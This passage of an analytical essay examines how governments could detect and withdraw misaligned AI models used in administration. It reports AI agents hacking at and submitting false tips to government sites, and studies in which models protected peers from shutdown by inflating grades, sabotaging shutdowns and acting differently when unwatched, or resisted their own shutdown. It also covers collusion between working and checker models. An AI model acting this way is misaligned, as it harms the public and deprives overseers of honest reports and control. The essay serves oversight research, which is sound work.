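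On 17 June, agents that apparently belonged to OpenAI sent more than 200,000 requests to an Education Department website and made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack it. They seem to have been trying to answer a test question about school counsellors. Cable, Chiu and colleagues found the traces in a public web archive and told the department on 25 September, 100 days later (*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, 2026). The department then investigated and found no effect on its website or databases, but that doesn't show whether anybody had noticed the agents in June.

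OpenAI announced on the same day that its models had also used two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways, but that it had found no access to anything non-public. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that the findings came from a continuing review and that outside researchers had alerted the company to some of the activity.

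Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases involving federal, state and local sites. In some, Claude worked around restrictions on data, and in another it submitted a sensitive form. The company judged the effects minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency.

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders, saying it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. The model had been making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable",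 according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

A spam filter had caught the tip on the first night, so it never reached a homicide detective. But nobody learned from this that an AI was sending false evidence to the police. An agency could stop many improper acts this way, one at a time, and never discover that they came from the same source.

None of these delays seems to have required deception. Anthropic found that each of the earlier incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests involved a single instance that neither coordinated with others nor tried to hide what it had done. The earliest dated from April, but the company did not find it until July. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. *Building a more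 secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) lists real-time monitoring among the changes AISI made afterwards. If specialists were not monitoring their agents in real time, most ministries probably are not either. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what the agents can do.

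The same events support the claim that one discovery leads to others. Willison (2026) recounts that once Anthropic decided to look, it found the six test runs that mattered among more than 141,000. That is about one in 23,500, so an auditor taking samples would be unlikely to find them. But Anthropic had all the logs in one place and a reason to search them. A government's logs are spread over agencies and suppliers, and someone would need the authority to search them all.

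Delay also makes a high chance of detection less useful. If the copies commit ten improper acts a day, the 300 acts that make detection 95% likely take a month. If word then takes 81 days to reach the agency, as it did in Philadelphia, the copies will have committed about 1,100 acts before the agency can respond. For pension decisions, this is bad but mostly reversible. In a constitutional crisis that lasts a week, detection in the fourth month comes too late to affect the outcome. These delays also come only from incidents that somebody eventually found, so they don't account for incidents that remain undiscovered.

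An insider might take more or less time to catch than these agents did. The false tip may have gone to spam because it came from a stranger through a public website. A copy working in the police records office would have entered the same words from a trusted account, and a detective might have acted on them within days. But the department would have had its own log of that copy's work and an official responsible for it, so it would not have had to wait for a company in another state to search its own files.

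## Would a second, different model help?

A government that can't count on catching a misaligned model in time could buy a second model from a different company. The second model could serve as a *checker*, which reads the working model's output and flags whatever looks wrong, or as a *replacement*, which takes over if ministers have to withdraw the working model. In the invented country, the procurement office might have a rival company's model rescore every bid, and the interior ministry might keep one in reserve for the identity register.

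A checker with its own weights would not automatically repeat the working model's mistakes, as another copy would. But the two may still fail on the same files, and software engineers found in the 1980s that this risk is easy to underestimate.

### Programs written apart that failed together

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a vote settles any disagreement. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports that cheap AI-written code has revived interest in it. The vote helps only if the versions rarely fail on the same input. Advocates assumed that programmers working separately would make unrelated mistakes.

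Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, and each version ran on a million test cases. The versions were very reliable, averaging about 700 failures per million tests. If those failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same test about 130 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight versions failed at once.

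On these figures, a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would fail about 37 times in a million. An average single version fails 19 times as often, so the vote is well worth having. But if the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

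Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, examined why separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs. Some programmers had made the same logical error because part of the problem was hard. Others had made different errors, in different parts of the program, that happened to cause failures on the same inputs. The researchers concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would not have helped much.

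When some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that it had examined only one aspect of the method, whether versions fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, added that independence cannot be assumed, and that no experiment can establish it for systems that must almost never fail. A benefits office can count how often two models miss the same error in ten thousand claims, but a constitutional crisis, which may happen once in a generation, is too rare for such a count.

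### Different companies, similar mistakes

Two good models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so a useful measure has to subtract that agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

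Two models "agree" on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions. Goel and colleagues refine the formula to account for each model's confidence and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

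Suppose the benefits office makes 100,000 yes-or-no decisions a year, and the working model and the checker each get 1% of them wrong. An official settles every case where they disagree. The table applies the basic formula to these invented figures.

| Similarity of the two models | Of the working model's 1,000 errors, how many the checker repeats | Cases on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 1,980 |
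| 0.1 | 109 | 1,782 |
| 0.5 | 505 | 990 |
| 1 (always wrong together) | 1,000 | 0 |

Even a similarity of 0.1 multiplies the shared errors by eleven. The table also shows that a checker that rarely disagrees is a bad sign. If an office chose the model with the fewest disagreements to save its officials' time, it would get the one that repeats the most of the first model's mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also tested models as judges. They gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions from 14 fields, and nine models marked the written answers as right or wrong without seeing the solutions. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher the judge's marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because better models both resembled good judges and deserved higher marks, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge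 from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a more capable Llama model 67%. Choosing a judge from outside the working model's family would not remove this bias, because judges also favoured similar models from other developers.

In the same study, strong models gained more from training on a weaker model's answers when the two were less alike, so a different model does have something to add. But such models are getting harder to find. Among more than 100 models with public weights, Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of models from different developers became more alike as capability rose. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Sharing a provider or a design made errors more alike, but the larger and more accurate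 models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied actions instead of exam answers. They had seven models trade a single asset in 64 scenarios that varied its true value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. For each model, they removed the part of its trading that responded to the gap between price and true value, then compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models. These remainders matched more closely in pairs with higher average capability. Sharing a provider made no significant difference. According to the paper, two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company.

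Averaging across models therefore removes only some of the error. If *ρ* is the average correlation between models and *σ*² is the variance of one model's remaining behaviour, the variance of the average of *N* models is

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*² ÷ *N* + *ρσ*².

Adding models shrinks only the left-hand term. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half the variance.

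The finding about providers is weaker than the one about capability. At most about three of the 21 pairs shared a provider, which is too few to rule out an effect, and Kim and colleagues found such an effect in a much larger sample. The 21 pairs also come from only seven models, so they are not 21 independent pieces of evidence. A government that switches suppliers probably gains some independence, but less than the change of company suggests.

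In another experiment, Ross and colleagues filled simulated markets with copies of one model at a time. Prices tracked true value better than they did with random traders. The researchers then gave every copy the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the asset's stated value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the pricing error rose to five to seven times that of random traders. No market mixed different models, so the experiment does not show whether variety would have helped. But Ross and colleagues argue that a common source of false information would mislead different models together. If every ministry's model reads the same faulty intelligence brief, buying models from four companies will not help much unless the checker has its own sources.

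None of these studies measured models' goals, and two models can make the same error without sharing a goal. Both may accept a forged invoice, for example, because the forgery is good. Correlated errors are still fairly direct evidence for the uncoordinated version of the insider argument, since a bias that capable models share will survive a change of supplier. They bear on the coordinated version mainly through oversight, because a checker that misses the same signs as the working model would let a plan pass without having any goal of protecting it.

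### Would the checker report what it saw?

A checker might also recognise the misconduct and keep quiet. In 2022 the engineer Eric Drexler disputed the common belief that several highly capable AI systems would inevitably collude against the people using them. Drexler considered question-answering systems, with some proposing solutions and others looking for faults, and set out conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The last column of the table applies these conditions to the invented country.

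| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | A working model and a checker in an ordinary ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few must take part | Many must take part | Two are enough |
| Effect of a defector | The plan survives | The plan fails | One honest report could start an inquiry |
| Likeness | They share histories and aims | They differ, or have opposed tasks | Different companies, similar training |
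| Communication | Any system can reach any other | Information flows through a few set channels | Shared records connect them |
| Decisions | They repeat, and each can see the other's | Each is a single move | They repeat every day |
| Knowledge | All know the situation | Each lacks part of it | Much of it is public |

The ordinary ministry does badly on most rows, but it could change several of them. It could use several checkers from different companies, let any one of them raise the alarm, and show each a single file with no memory of earlier ones. Drexler also suggested rerunning a system from a saved state with altered inputs, so that a lie that worked once might fail on the next trial. Copies of one model would count as a single source of information. Drexler deliberately claimed only that some arrangements defeat collusion, so an example of one that fails does not refute the claim.

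Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, replied that it is hubris to expect twenty systems much smarter than people to inform on each other when all of them do better by cooperating. He argued that they would reach an agreement, since each could model how the others reason and cooperate with those likely to reciprocate. Humans could not join the agreement because they cannot model the systems well enough to know which promises to trust. In his view, a reliable incentive to defect would require two systems with exactly opposite goals, and nobody knows how to build those.

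Others in the discussion objected that AIs with unrelated goals would compete for the same resources, and that one truthful system could get all the rest shut down. The reply to the first objection was that two rivals would both prefer an even chance of winning everything to both being shut down. A later argument on Yudkowsky's side relies less on superhuman reasoning. It compares the AIs to colonial powers that hated each other but still divided up other people's land, because they negotiated with each other constantly and met the inhabitants only occasionally. In a ministry, the working model and the checker might exchange thousands of records in the time it takes an official to read one report.

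The two positions are closer than they sound for administrative AI in 2026. Yudkowsky accepted that developers could probably keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, and mainly doubted that such systems would be strong enough to prevent a later catastrophe. A benefits office only needs a checker that reports bad decisions this year, and Drexler's conditions look like good engineering advice for building one. They are much less reassuring for a checker far more capable than the officials who designed its channels.

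### What models did when a report would shut down another

In Drexler's debate, systems collude because they gain by it. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, found models protecting one another without any evident gain. They tested eight leading models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese companies. In six scenarios set in a fictional AI company, a model had to assess another AI agent's work or manage the files that agent ran on, and doing so faithfully would lead to the other agent's shutdown or deletion. Nobody asked the model to prevent that. It learned only how well the two had worked together, from company files or a memory summary.

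All eight models sometimes protected the other agent. They marked its work too generously, interfered with the shutdown, acted differently when they believed nobody was watching, or kept its files from deletion. The rates varied widely with the model, the scenario and the history, and reached 99%. Protection was strongest when the peer was cooperative, but it also occurred when the peer was mixed or uncooperative. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, refusing the task and asking for an appeal on the other agent's behalf. An open refusal is far better for an office than a false report, because somebody sees it.

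The models seem reluctant to harm a colleague of any kind, which makes it doubtful that they side with AIs in particular. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, reran the main experiments on five of the models and found the same pattern, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 percentage points. It then kept the work history the same but replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad assessment. The four models tested did not protect the AI significantly more or less than the human. This reluctance is less sinister than a conspiracy among AIs, but a checker with the same trait would also go easy on a corrupt official.

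Critics also objected that the experiments were staged and that the models may have recognised a simulation and played along. AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* reports this objection and Yujin Potter's reply that the team had never claimed the models had a real motive to protect their peers. Earlier work partly supports the critics. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind found that models schemed to save themselves almost exclusively when their prompts stressed how much their goal mattered. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. One model also often showed the behaviour in software that companies use to run real agents, though the scenario was still invented.

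Not every model behaves this way. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave four models decisions about shutdowns and found that some quietly overrode the instruction, some refused on principle and some complied fully. Models also responded differently to their own shutdown when another agent was present. GPT-4o resisted in 1% of trials without a peer and 43% with one. A ministry could therefore look for a compliant checker, but it would have to test each candidate alongside other agents, because testing it alone might miss the problem.

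A ministry could also keep the checker from knowing what depends on its answer. In the experiments, the model knew whose work it was assessing and that a bad mark would get that model shut down. A procurement checker needs only the bids and the scoring rules. To measure leniency, whatever its cause, officials could give the checker files with planted errors, tell it in half of them that a bad report would lead to the other model's withdrawal, and compare how many errors it reports in each half. This test would not expose a checker that recognised it was being tested.

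### Withdrawing a model that fills every post

If the checker does report and investigators confirm that the model is misaligned in most of its posts, ministers have to remove a system that drafts the benefits decisions, screens the bids, briefs the cabinet and runs the register. Switching it off would be like dismissing the civil service in a day. Iraq came close to this in May 2003, when the American-led occupation barred the upper ranks of the Baath party from public jobs and dissolved the army a week later. Tens of thousands of officials lost their jobs, including many who knew how the ministries worked, and the authorities later took some of them back. A misaligned model could explain where the files are, as dismissed officials can, but nobody should rely on its explanation.

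Delays would build up quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the benefits office had 200 officials who each decided 500 claims a year, and that it kept 40 after the model arrived. If the office loses the model and needs six months to rebuild its staff, 50,000 claims will come in during that time and the 40 officials will decide 10,000, leaving a backlog of 40,000. The restored team of 200 could keep up with new claims but would never clear the backlog. A team of 240 would need two years to clear it.

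A gradual withdrawal would avoid the backlog, but it would leave a misaligned model at work and, if its copies share an aim, warn them all that they will soon be withdrawn. Ministers could instead start with the most dangerous copies. They could immediately cut off those that act without review, such as the one that suspends credentials, and let others continue summarising files for officials who know not to trust them. This is possible only if the administration has prepared a fallback in advance.

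The fallback has to include staff who can still do the work. Skills fade without practice, even among people who know the rules, so an office could have its officials decide a random tenth of claims without AI. Their decisions would also give the office a standard for judging the model's.

It also has to include another supplier whose model has already done the work. A contract alone is not enough, because the new model would need access rights, tested instructions and enough computing capacity to take over thousands of posts in a day. The second supplier must also be independent of the first during a failure. Sahoo and Shenk count a fallback as independent only if the systems it might have to replace cannot alter, block or impersonate any part of it, including its staff, provider, power and the service that confirms users' identities. A reserve model that officials can reach only through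 the identity copy's login system would fail this test. Sahoo and Shenk allow different fallbacks for different emergencies, but assume that officials know which one to use.

Records are the easiest part to neglect. If the withdrawn model condensed every medical file into a summary and the office discarded the originals, its successor would have to rely on the old model's account of each claimant. The office needs to keep the originals in a form that people and other software can read, and to know which entries the model made so that officials can reopen only those.

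No government has had to withdraw a model from posts like these, but several have dropped other technology suppliers. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security gave civilian agencies 30 days to find any Kaspersky security software on their systems, 60 days to plan its removal and 90 days to begin removing it. Substitutes were easy to buy, and few office procedures depended on the brand. In July 2020 Britain ordered telecoms companies to strip Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, at an expected cost of up to £2 billion. The Post Office was still running its branches on Horizon in 2025, more than five years after a High Court judge had ruled on the software's faults. The speed of replacement evidently depended on how much work relied on the product, rather than on how serious the problem was.

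A language model resembles both extremes. It is technically easy to replace, because another model can read the same instructions, and US government offices kept running after the government broke with Anthropic. But the agencies had other models available, and most of their staff had used AI only for assistance. Even so, the National Security Agency reportedly kept using Mythos. An office that has let its staff go and redesigned its procedures around a model is closer to the Post Office's position.

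### The price of variety

Every additional model needs its own vetting, so a security office with a fixed budget will vet each one less thoroughly. As an invented example, suppose each model has an independent 1% chance of being misaligned. The office detects misalignment 90% of the time if it puts all its effort into one model, but 70% of the time if it divides that effort among four.

| | One model in 1,000 posts | Four models in 250 posts each |
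|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one misaligned model gets through | 0.1% | About 1.2% |
| Posts affected if exactly one does | 1,000 | 250 |
| Expected number of misaligned posts | 1 | 3 |
| Chance that all 1,000 posts are misaligned | 0.1% | Less than one in a billion |

Using different models makes a total failure almost impossible here, but it also makes it about twelve times as likely that at least one misaligned model gets through. The last row also assumes that the models fail independently, which was not true of Knight and Leveson's programs. If companies train their models in similar ways and make the same mistakes, the chance that all four are misaligned could be far higher.

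Whether the trade is worth making depends on how many posts a misaligned model needs to do serious harm. Slanting a whole government's policy takes hundreds of posts, so dividing them among four models would make that harder. Leaking a secret or creating a false credential takes only one post, so using more models raises the chance that one of them will do it. A government could therefore give as few models as possible access to the identity register, and use models from two different companies where a payment needs two approvals. A misaligned model could act alone at the register, but in the payments office it would also need the other model to make the same mistake or keep quiet.
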